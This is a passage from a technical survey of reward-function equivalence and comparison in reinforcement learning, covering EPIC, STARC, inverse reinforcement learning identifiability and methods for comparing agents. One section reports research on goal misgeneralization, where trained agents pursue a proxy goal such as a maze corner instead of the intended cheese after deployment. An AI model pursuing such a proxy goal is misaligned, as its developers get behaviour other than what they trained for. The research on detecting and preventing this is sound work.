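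Rewards can change much more without changing the actions of a greedy agent, which always takes the best action. Suppose the reward for leaving the right state is 9.9 instead of 2. A greedy agent with A's other rewards still goes left, as it would if the reward were −1,000. A softmax agent at temperature 1 goes left only about 52% of the time when the reward is 9.9.

Skalse and colleagues define *optimality-preserving transformations* to cover all changes of this kind. A new reward function R₂ qualifies if there is some function Ψ (psi) of the states such that, for every state and action,

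E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old rewards. Ψ serves as the new state-value function. A designer can choose it freely, apart from the value of 0 at the end, and then set the rewards so that every optimal action achieves Ψ(s) and every other action falls short. The shortfall can be any positive amount, and it can differ from one action to the next.

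However, changing the rewards can change an agent's actions even if the individual rewards stay in the same order. Suppose one path gives rewards of 3 and then 3, while a second gives 5 and then 0. Without discounting, the first path has the higher total, 6 to 5. Squaring every reward preserves their order and leaves 0 at 0, but the totals become 18 and 25, so the agent switches paths. The agent chooses by total reward, and the order of the individual rewards doesn't determine the order of the totals.

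### Which policies stay the same

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward function leave three kinds of policy unchanged. An optimal policy takes only the best actions. A softmax policy, as they define it, chooses at random but favours actions with higher values, which are calculated assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. A *maximum-entropy* policy maximises the return plus a bonus for random choices, so its action values take account of its future randomness.

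| Change to the rewards | Effect on optimal state values | Optimal policy unchanged? | Softmax policy unchanged? | Maximum-entropy policy unchanged? | Harmless in every environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Each falls by φ(s) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S′-redistribution | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Positive scaling | Each is multiplied by c | Yes | No | No | Yes, for optimal policies |
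| Optimality-preserving transformation | Can become any values | Yes | Not in general | Not in general | No |
| Change that only keeps rewards in order, with 0 fixed | Varies | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general | No |

The results for optimal policies concern the full set of best actions in each state, so they don't settle how an agent breaks ties.

The theorems also rule out anything further. Two reward functions give the same softmax policy, at a given temperature, only if they differ by potential shaping and redistribution, and the same is true of the maximum-entropy policy. The proof for the maximum-entropy policy shows why. At temperature τ, this agent's action values satisfy

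Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)], where V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

and it picks actions by softmax on Q. Softmax probabilities stay the same if all the action values in a state move by the same amount, and under no other change. So if two reward functions R₁ and R₂ give the same policy, there must be some function φ with Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − φ(s). The formula for V then gives V₂(s) = V₁(s) − φ(s). Solving the first equation for the average reward gives

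E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = Q₂(s, a) − γE[V₂(S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′) + γφ(S′) − φ(s)]

Averaged over the possible next states, R₂ is therefore R₁ with potential shaping. R₂ can otherwise differ from R₁ only in how it spreads that average over those states, which is redistribution.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) combine these results with an analysis of what happens when an observer has the wrong model of how an agent chooses. They point out that allowing rewards to depend on the next state reveals structure that some earlier studies missed by assuming that rewards depend only on the state, or only on the state and action.

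This extra structure matters when the environment changes. At the fork, the left road always leads to the left-hand state, so the reward for taking the left road and ending up in the right-hand state has no effect. If that reward is −1,000 and the agent starts to get lost on 1% of its journeys, the left road is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (2 − 1,000) = −0.08, and the agent goes right. Without the penalty, the left road would be worth 9.92.

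Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When two environments differ in the next-state probabilities for some states and actions, two reward functions can give identical action values in one environment but completely unrelated average rewards for those states and actions in the other. This is a serious limitation for anyone who infers a reward function from behaviour in one environment and hopes to use it in another.

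### Why subtracting rewards doesn't work

Reward functions that people write or learn from data are rarely exactly equivalent, so it helps to measure how different they are. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why subtracting one from the other, step by step, fails as a measure. Multiplying a reward function by a huge positive number puts it far from the original but doesn't change how it ranks policies. A reward function with tiny values is also very close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

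Another approach is to train an agent on each reward function and compare what the agents do. This takes a lot of computation, and an agent may do badly because its training failed, even if the reward function is good. The comparison can also miss differences between the reward functions. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward function that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on the learned function will go to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, which the user likes least.

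### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed *EPIC*, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, as a way to compare reward functions directly. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that doesn't depend on shaping, a step called *canonicalisation*:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws from distributions that the user picks. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′ and subtracts both the average reward for leaving s and a constant. If shaping raises φ(s) by 1, the reward for the step from s to s′ and the average reward for leaving s both fall by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. A change in φ(s′) cancels in the same way.

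Take agents A and E as an example, and suppose the random draws are uniform over the fork, the left state, the right state and the end. The formula uses a reward for every pair of states, including steps that no road allows, so assume that A's reward depends only on the state it leaves and that E's follows from the potentials. E's reward for the step from the fork to the left state is 9. E's average reward is 2 for leaving the left state, 1 for leaving the fork and 3 overall, so the standard form is 9 + 2 − 1 − 3 = 7. For A, the same calculation gives 0 + 10 − 0 − 3 = 7.

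| Step | A's reward | E's reward | Standard form for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork to left | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Left to end | 10 | 1 | −3 |
| Fork to right | 0 | −5 | −1 |
| Right to end | 2 | 7 | −3 |

The two journeys now total 4 and −4, so the left road is still ahead by 8.

EPIC then removes differences in scale by calculating the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is

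D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Shaping and positive scaling don't change it.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on *regret*, the return an agent loses under one reward function by following the best policy for another. The regret under R₁ is at most

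16K‖R₁‖D/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R₁‖ is the typical size of the rewards (their root mean square), and K measures how well the chosen distribution of steps covers the steps that the two optimal policies take. If the distribution gives some step a tenth of the probability that one of these policies gives it, K must be at least 10. As the distance approaches 0, so does the regret, even in an untested environment. But the bound is very loose. With four states, two actions, a uniform distribution and γ = 0.9, K can be as high as 32, which makes the bound 5,120 times ‖R₁‖D, so it is useful only when D is tiny.

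In practice, EPIC distance predicted agents' performance better than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues trained several reward models for a maze in which a moving point must get around a wall to reach a goal. One model learned from reward labels and another from preferences between paths, and their distances from the true rewards were 0.04 and 0.07. Agents trained on these models scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true rewards. Two models that learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them scored about −27 and −31. The ranking of the models was roughly the same in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

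In this experiment, the method that learned from demonstrations trained a policy together with each reward model. Those policies acted well, scoring between −5 and −5.5, but any new agent trained from scratch on the reward models learned to act badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward models were reasonable only for the steps that the original policy took.

### Where EPIC goes wrong

The distance can be misleading if the chosen distribution leaves out important steps. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward function called Mirage. It matched the true rewards except near one remote state, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Mirage was only 0.02 from the true rewards when measured on the steps of a randomly moving agent, closer than either of the good reward models. On the steps of an expert agent, the distance was almost 0. Yet an agent trained on Mirage scored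 about −30. The problem showed up only on a mixture of random and expert movement, where the distance was 0.40.

Canonicalisation also uses rewards for combinations of states that never occur in practice. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward model's outputs for these combinations are unreliable because it has no training data for them. The paper instead proposes *DARD* (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws next states from the environment's transition probabilities but has no accompanying bound on regret.

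EPIC's bound also has a weakness in how it measures regret. Skalse and colleagues argue in *STARC* that regret should be judged relative to the range of returns an agent can get, from the worst policy to the best. They prove that no constant multiple of the EPIC distance is an upper bound on regret measured this way.

This happens in an invented case where A gets an extra reward of one million for going from the end back to the fork, which is impossible. A second agent gets the same million for the same impossible step, but its other rewards are the negatives of A's. The million dominates both standard forms, so the EPIC distance is close to 0. But the second agent goes right, which loses 8 points by A's rewards, the entire range of A's possible returns. EPIC's bound still holds, because the million makes ‖R₁‖ very large.

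EPIC can also make the opposite error, assigning a large distance to two reward functions that no agent could tell apart because they differ only on impossible steps. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that EPIC gives no lower limit on regret, and argue that no distance can do so for every environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, and rewards depend only on states, all policies earn the same expected reward, so regret is always zero.

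However, it is sometimes an advantage that EPIC does not depend on the environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions for a small grid, Path and Cliff, that have the same optimal policy if the agent's moves always succeed. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy under Cliff takes a longer route to stay away from a large penalty. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27, which correctly indicates that their optimal policies could differ.

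### STARC

*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that take the environment into account. Each one has three steps:

1. Canonicalise the rewards, removing both potential shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its size, which removes positive scaling. (If all the canonical rewards are 0, they stay at 0.)
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

Skalse and colleagues offer a simple way to do the first step. Choose any policy π, calculate its state values under the given rewards, and use

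c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S′)]

This is the advantage of action a under π. Any policy π works, as long as it is the same for both reward functions. The size in the second step can be the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can get. Amitai and Amir's rescaling of action values to the range 0 to 1 is similar.

In the fork example, suppose each agent's reward for leaving a state is the value it assigns to that state, and that π chooses a road at random. With two roads, the fork is worth 6 to A under π, so the left road has an advantage of 4 and the right road −4. The advantages are 0.5 and −0.5 for B, and −0.1 and 0.1 for C. Dividing each pair by its Euclidean length makes A and B identical and puts C as far from them as possible. With three roads, the same calculation gives less extreme distances.

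| Agents | Two roads: distance | Two roads: same choice? | Three roads: distance | Three roads: same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | Yes | 1.23 | No |
| A and C | 2 | No | 1.66 | No |
| B and C | 2 | No | 0.63 | Yes |

The largest possible distance is 2. In this example the distances are small when the agents make the same choice and large when they don't.

The STARC distance between B and C is 0.63 even when they both take the third road, because it compares how two reward functions rank *all* policies. C still prefers the right road to the left, while B prefers the left. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 if and only if the two rankings are the same, which is true exactly when the reward functions differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

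They also prove that the distance limits regret from both sides. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of π under R₁. If R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant. There is also a smaller constant L for which some pair of policies loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case regret, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy would be costly. With three roads, for instance, an agent that moved from the left road to the right would improve by C's standards but lose 1 point by B's, half of B's range. Any other distance with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

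To test how well these distances predict regret in typical cases, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The regret of optimal policies had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC, 0.782 with DARD and 0.856 with a comparable STARC distance. A different way of measuring size and distance raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, while another choice reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation to 0.052.

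STARC distances are harder to estimate when there are too many states to list. Skalse and colleagues estimated one for a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. A shaped copy of the true rewards should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward function and 1.71 for the negative of the true rewards. The order was right, but equivalent reward functions can evidently get an estimate as high as 0.90. The researchers think this is probably because the calculation adds up absolute values, so random errors can't cancel.

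The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and they apply to one environment at a time. Two reward functions with a STARC distance of 0 can lead to different actions once the transition probabilities change, as in the example with the penalty of −1,000 for getting lost. STARC is therefore the better choice when the environment is known and fixed. EPIC is safer if the environment might change, but it needs good coverage of the steps that might matter.

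### Newer ways to compare reward functions

Some recent research measures distance according to what the reward function is for. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines one distance for planning, which is 0 whenever two reward functions have the same optimal policies in the given environment. With three roads open, B and C would have a planning distance of 0, instead of STARC's 0.63. The planning distance is more useful to someone who only wants to know which road the agents will take. The STARC distance is more useful if the third road might close again, or if the agents haven't finished learning and may settle for a second-best policy.

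Canonicalisation in distances like EPIC requires averages over many steps, but a dataset may contain only a small fraction of the possible steps. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses this practical problem.

EPIC, DARD and STARC all require a second reward function to compare against, and designers often don't have one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a person's judgements instead. Its *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* compares how a person ranks a set of paths, or of probability distributions over paths, with how the reward function ranks them by expected return. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked the opposite way, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. It can also compare two reward functions.

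Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping preserves these rankings if and only if all the paths have the same distribution of starting states. This condition matters for agents A and E. Both rank left above right for journeys that start at the fork, so the coefficient is 1. But if one journey starts at the left state and the other at the right state, A gives them values of 10 and 2, and E gives them 1 and 7. The coefficient is then −1, although the two agents act identically everywhere.

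The coefficient also doesn't measure how strongly each agent prefers one path to another. With three roads, B ranks them third, left, right, while C ranks them third, right, left. They agree on two pairs of roads and disagree on one, so the coefficient is 1/3. A ranks the roads left, third, right, and its coefficient with B is also 1/3. The coefficient is the same in both comparisons, even though B and C take the same road and A takes a different one, because a disagreement about the top two roads counts the same as one about the bottom two.

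In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between reward functions for a small simulated task in which an agent manages hunger and thirst. Seeing the coefficient raised their success rate at picking reward functions that produced good policies by 41%, and 82% preferred having it. With so few participants and only one task, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

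## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about valuations

The distances in the previous section compare reward functions that someone has already written down or learned. But an observer of a person, an animal or an unfamiliar robot can usually see only its behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring rewards from behaviour. In this section, "valuation" means a reward function, except where the text names state values.

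How accurately an observer must infer an agent's rewards depends on the purpose. An engineer who only wants a machine to imitate a demonstrator doesn't need the demonstrator's true rewards, as Skalse and Abate point out, but someone who wants to know the demonstrator's goals does. Even then, some uncertainty is harmless. Skalse and colleagues consider the data good enough if every reward function that fits them gives the same answer to the observer's question. At the two-road fork, for example, an observer who can't tell A's rewards from B's can still predict the next choice, unless the third road might open.

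The simplest method assumes that the agent acts optimally and that the observer knows the discount factor and where each action leads. The agent's action in each state must be worth at least as much as every alternative. Each comparison gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and the observer keeps all the reward functions that satisfy every inequality. A's choice gives only one inequality, which requires the left road to be worth at least as much as the right. A's rewards of 10 and 2 satisfy it, and so do B's rewards of 3 and 2. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, because both roads are then worth the same.

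### Two kinds of hidden difference

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty about an agent's reward function. A difference between two reward functions is *representational* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment, whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor. It is *experimental* if they have the same optimal policies in the environments the observer has tried but would have different ones in some other environment.

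A representational difference, by definition, does not affect optimal behaviour anywhere, so only an experimental difference can lead two optimal agents to act differently later. The difference between A and B is experimental, and the third road reveals it.

In Amin and Singh's setting, each state has its own reward and tasks never end. They prove that a difference is representational exactly when one reward function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, like the same sum in dollars and in cents. Their result doesn't involve potential shaping, which changes the reward for a step between two states. A reward for a single state generally can't express that change.

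If an agent's reward is the same in every state, all actions are equally good for it, so constant rewards are consistent with any behaviour in any number of environments. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to be right only about agents that prefer some states to others.

### Adding options and environments

Amin and Singh illustrate experimental differences with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to square x. The agent may value only x, or also a square y along the way. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new routes show that y is rewarding too. In a further maze, the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If it discounts at γ = 0.8 and no other square gives a reward, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

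An experimenter with complete control over the transition probabilities needs very few experiments. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in a state or switch to its partner. The preferred states go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best is left. A similar tournament finds the worst.
2. In every other state, the agent can stay or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where the state lies on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

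Each experiment tests many states at once. With 1,000 states, the tournaments take about 20 experiments, and another 7 locate every state to within 0.01.

A and B also respond differently to a gamble. Suppose they can take either the third road or a new road that leads to the left state with probability p and otherwise to the right state. A values the third state at 4, a quarter of the way from the right state's 2 to the left state's 10, so A accepts the gamble if p is above 25%. B refuses it whatever p is, because B values the third state more than either outcome.

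Real experimenters rarely have this much control, so Amin and Singh also tested one who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. An algorithm that chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible reduced this error to 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also uses many tasks, with the aim of drawing inferences that carry over to new ones.

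### Choice frequencies

An optimal agent's choice shows which action is better but not by how much. A softmax agent reveals more, because its choice frequencies depend on the size of the gap:

Q(left) − Q(right) = τ log(P(left)/P(right))

The observer needs to know the temperature τ to use this formula, because A at temperature 8 and B at temperature 1 both go left 73% of the time. Opening the third road lets the observer tell these two apart, but the observer still can't distinguish A at temperature 8 from an agent at temperature 1 with all of A's values divided by 8.

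| Agent | Left | Right | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, temperature 8 | 54% | 20% | 26% |
| B, temperature 1 | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| A's values divided by 8, temperature 1 | 54% | 20% | 26% |

Adding more roads wouldn't help, because softmax probabilities depend only on values divided by the temperature. An observer can therefore use choice frequencies to work out the relative sizes of an agent's value gaps. For example, A's gap between left and right is four times its gap between third and right. But the observer can't tell whether the agent cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully without knowing either the temperature or the true size of at least one gap.

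### Changing the discount factor or the dynamics

Even with a known temperature, choice frequencies in one environment say nothing about state values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for maximum-entropy agents. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any list of state values v. Exactly one reward function produces both:

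R(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Counting the unknowns suggests why a policy alone does not determine the rewards. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers correspond to the n state values.

An action value combines immediate and later rewards, so changing the discount factor changes their relative weights. For example, agent E has A's rewards plus potential shaping, so it gets most of the left road's reward on arrival, while A gets it on leaving. At temperature 8 and γ = 1, both go left 73% of the time. If γ falls to 0.5, the gap between A's action values for left and right shrinks to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, while E's grows to (9 + 0.5) − (−5 + 3.5) = 11. A then goes left 62% of the time and E 80%.

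Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities, their policies together determine the rewards up to an added constant, provided the two situations differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to specify how much they must differ. The rewards cannot be identified if shaping them with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give the same new reward function, because that function then explains both policies.

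The fork is too simple to pass this test. A's choices under two discount factors show that A values the roads themselves equally, and that the reward for leaving the left state is 8 higher than for leaving the right one. They don't show whether those rewards are 10 and 2 or 20 and 12, because A never has to choose between leaving and doing something else.

A deadline can help an observer identify an agent's rewards, just as a change in the discount factor can. With one step left, the agent weighs only the immediate reward and any reward for its final state, but with more steps left it also weighs later rewards. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can then recover the rewards up to a constant if the rewards don't change over time, the observer knows the final reward, and the agent can reach every state and has enough variety in its routes.

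These results require the observer to know the temperature, the discount factors, the transition probabilities and the complete policies, and both agents to have the same rewards. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the inferred rewards. The theorem also assumes that rewards depend only on the state and action. The observer could not infer the previous section's penalty of −1,000 for getting lost if the agent never got lost in either environment.

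### Asking for comparisons of outcomes

An observer can also ask an agent to compare outcomes directly. A and E act identically in every environment as long as γ stays at 1, but they rank the left and right states in opposite orders, so an observer can tell them apart by asking which state they would rather start in.

This works only if the answers reflect returns. If they reflect advantages instead, as Knox and colleagues argue people's judgements do, A and E would give the same answers about any two journeys, because shaping doesn't change advantages.

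### Values and planning methods

All these tests assume something about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without any such assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its *planner*, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases, mistakes and limits. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

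Any reward function is then compatible with any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the rewards. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They then construct several rivals to the true pair:

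| Planner | Rewards | Implied view of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy regardless of rewards | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for others | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for others | It always does what it least wants |
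| Does what the true planner would do with the opposite rewards | The true rewards with the sign reversed | It wants the opposite and always gets it wrong |

The argument that simplicity can't pick out the true pair starts from the fact that running any compatible pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three rivals consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. The true pair also has to specify the agent's biases in detail. For instance, in an experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner has to include the strength of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

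Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex, and they support this with evidence but don't prove it. The fourth rival doesn't depend on this conjecture, because reversing the sign of both planner and rewards takes almost no extra code. The true values and their exact opposite are therefore about equally simple. The result does require a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language that gives the true pair a one-character name.

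All these pairs predict the same behaviour, so any of them can be used to forecast what a person will do, but the choice between them matters to someone who wants to help that person. A machine that maximised the fourth rival's rewards would always work against the person's wishes. Without assumptions about the planner, for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and makes the machine's loss at least half the largest possible.

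### Replies to the argument

One reply is to measure simplicity differently. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the rewards fails too, since each of the first three rivals has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude those three, but Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that using the first rival in some states and the second in others could meet this requirement.

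A more promising reply is to restrict the planner. Most methods assume that the agent acts optimally or makes random errors, as a softmax agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions *normative assumptions*, because they define what counts as acting sensibly and can't be derived from observation alone. They don't think this makes the task hopeless. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

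Researchers have also tried to make the assumed planner more realistic. Skalse and Abate describe models of people who discount the future hyperbolically (steeply at first, then more slowly) or dislike risk. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data but ran into serious practical difficulties.

Another reply is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could tell us which goal she has, because one version calculates from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour.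 We would still have to establish that a variable named "cards" represents the cards.

The argument is weaker for some artificial agents than for people. DoubleDQN, for example, is programmed to take the action with the highest estimated value, so that part of its planner is known. The argument applies more fully to a network that learned its own way of making decisions.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

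Restricting the planner helps only if the restriction is close to the truth. If an agent has A's values and acts greedily, but chooses at random on 10% of steps, it goes right 5% of the time. An observer who assumes softmax at temperature 1 would infer a value gap of log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 instead of the true 8.

This observer gets the order right, but a small mistake about the discount factor can reverse it. Suppose the left road gives rewards of −900 and then 910, for a total of 10, while the right road gives 500 and then −498, for a total of 2. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the left road at −900 + 900.9 = 0.9 and the right road at 500 − 493.02 = 6.98, so it goes right. An observer who believes that γ is 1 will wrongly conclude that the right road has the higher total reward. With larger rewards, an even smaller error could lead to the same mistake.

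*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which the standard methods tolerate a wrong assumption about the planner. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures how far off the inferred rewards can be. For a very wide class of assumed planners, it finds that accurate inference can't be guaranteed if there is any error, however small, in the observed policy, the discount factor or the transition probabilities. It concludes that guaranteeing reliable inferences about the real world may be prohibitively difficult.

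Inference may still usually work without a guarantee, because these results cover every possible reward function, including odd ones like the roads that cost 900 and pay 910. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong planners caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the planner became more accurate. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are mistaken about the agent's options, a mistake that can be catastrophic. For example, an observer who wrongly thinks the third road is open will see B go left and conclude that B prefers the left state to the third, when B actually prefers the third.

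### A proxy goal that matches the intended goal in training

Developers who train an agent know which rewards they used, but the agent's behaviour in training may also fit other goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies agents that remain capable in new situations but act as if they had a different goal. In its main example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, "go to the corner" is a *proxy goal* that works almost as well as "go to the cheese".

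A *level* is one layout of the maze. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C. A fraction α of training levels are C-distinguishing, and this fraction rises to β after deployment. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing.

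Their first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of the best average return. If α ≤ ε, one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere and loses more than βC of the true return after deployment. In training, this policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. After deployment, it loses more than C on a fraction β of levels.

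For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, a policy that always goes to the corner can come within 0.01 of the best score. If every deployment level is 0.5-distinguishing, the same policy can lose more than half a point on average. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective, *minimax expected regret*. An adversary picks the levels on which the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the agent trains to make this worst shortfall as small as possible. A policy that can see which level it is in could be optimal on all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. Any policy within ε of that minimum therefore falls at most ε short of the best possible expected return after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This guarantee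 holds only if the adversary can find distinguishing levels and the rewards on those levels are correct.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three grid-worlds. Agents trained in the ordinary way on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy goal unless levels that distinguished it from the intended goal were common enough.

| Grid-world | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed in ordinary training |
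|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

Training with an adversary usually did better, because the agent saw distinguishing levels far more often than it would have if levels were drawn at random. In Cheese in the Corner, every adversarial method tested worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best method made new levels by editing existing ones and had access to the exact maximum return for each level. It worked in all three grid-worlds at every non-zero fraction tested, down to 0.001%.

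Developers rarely know the exact best return on a level, but they can realistically substitute the highest score the agent has achieved on it. In Keys and Chests, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used this substitute. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high score by chance, and the adversary underestimates how much better the agent could do. The adversary must also be able to find distinguishing levels. When the original training levels included none, the level-editing method could still prevent the problem, but only if its edits could create such levels.

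## Methods that compare two agents by their disagreements

The tests in the previous section are meant to infer an agent's rewards from its choices. Someone who only has to choose between two agents may not need to know their rewards. If both agents are available as software, she can put them in the same state, see whether they act differently, and look up how highly each one values the states that follow. In this section, "valuation" means an agent's estimated state values, except where the text refers to rewards.

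### Summarising each agent separately

The most obvious way to compare two agents is to watch them both, but most of what an agent does is uninteresting. A self-driving car may spend an hour in a traffic jam. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore wrote an algorithm that picks out clips of an agent's most important decisions. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

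A state is important if the agent expects the worst action to be much worse than the best. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important states, each in a clip of 40 consecutive states.

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three agents that play Pac-Man, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, with average scores of about 2,300, 2,700 and 3,800. They asked 40 people to watch clips of two agents and choose one to play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were sometimes misleading, probably because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second study with 48 people, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids showing similar states worked even better for comparing the two agents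 closest in skill.

HIGHLIGHTS can fail to distinguish two good agents. Amitai and Amir point out that such agents may find the same states important and act the same way in them, so their clips look alike even if the agents act differently elsewhere. The half-gap rule explains why this is likely. Amitai and Amir used a later version of HIGHLIGHTS that measures importance by the action gap, and agents with similar values are sure to agree where that gap is large. This version therefore selects the states where such agents are least likely to differ.

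Importance also depends on the agent's own estimates. Amir and Amir note that a poorly trained agent may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important.

### How DISAGREEMENTS works

Amitai and Amir's alternative, DISAGREEMENTS, runs the two agents together, one as the *Leader* and the other as the *Disagreer*. Each agent always takes the action it values most.

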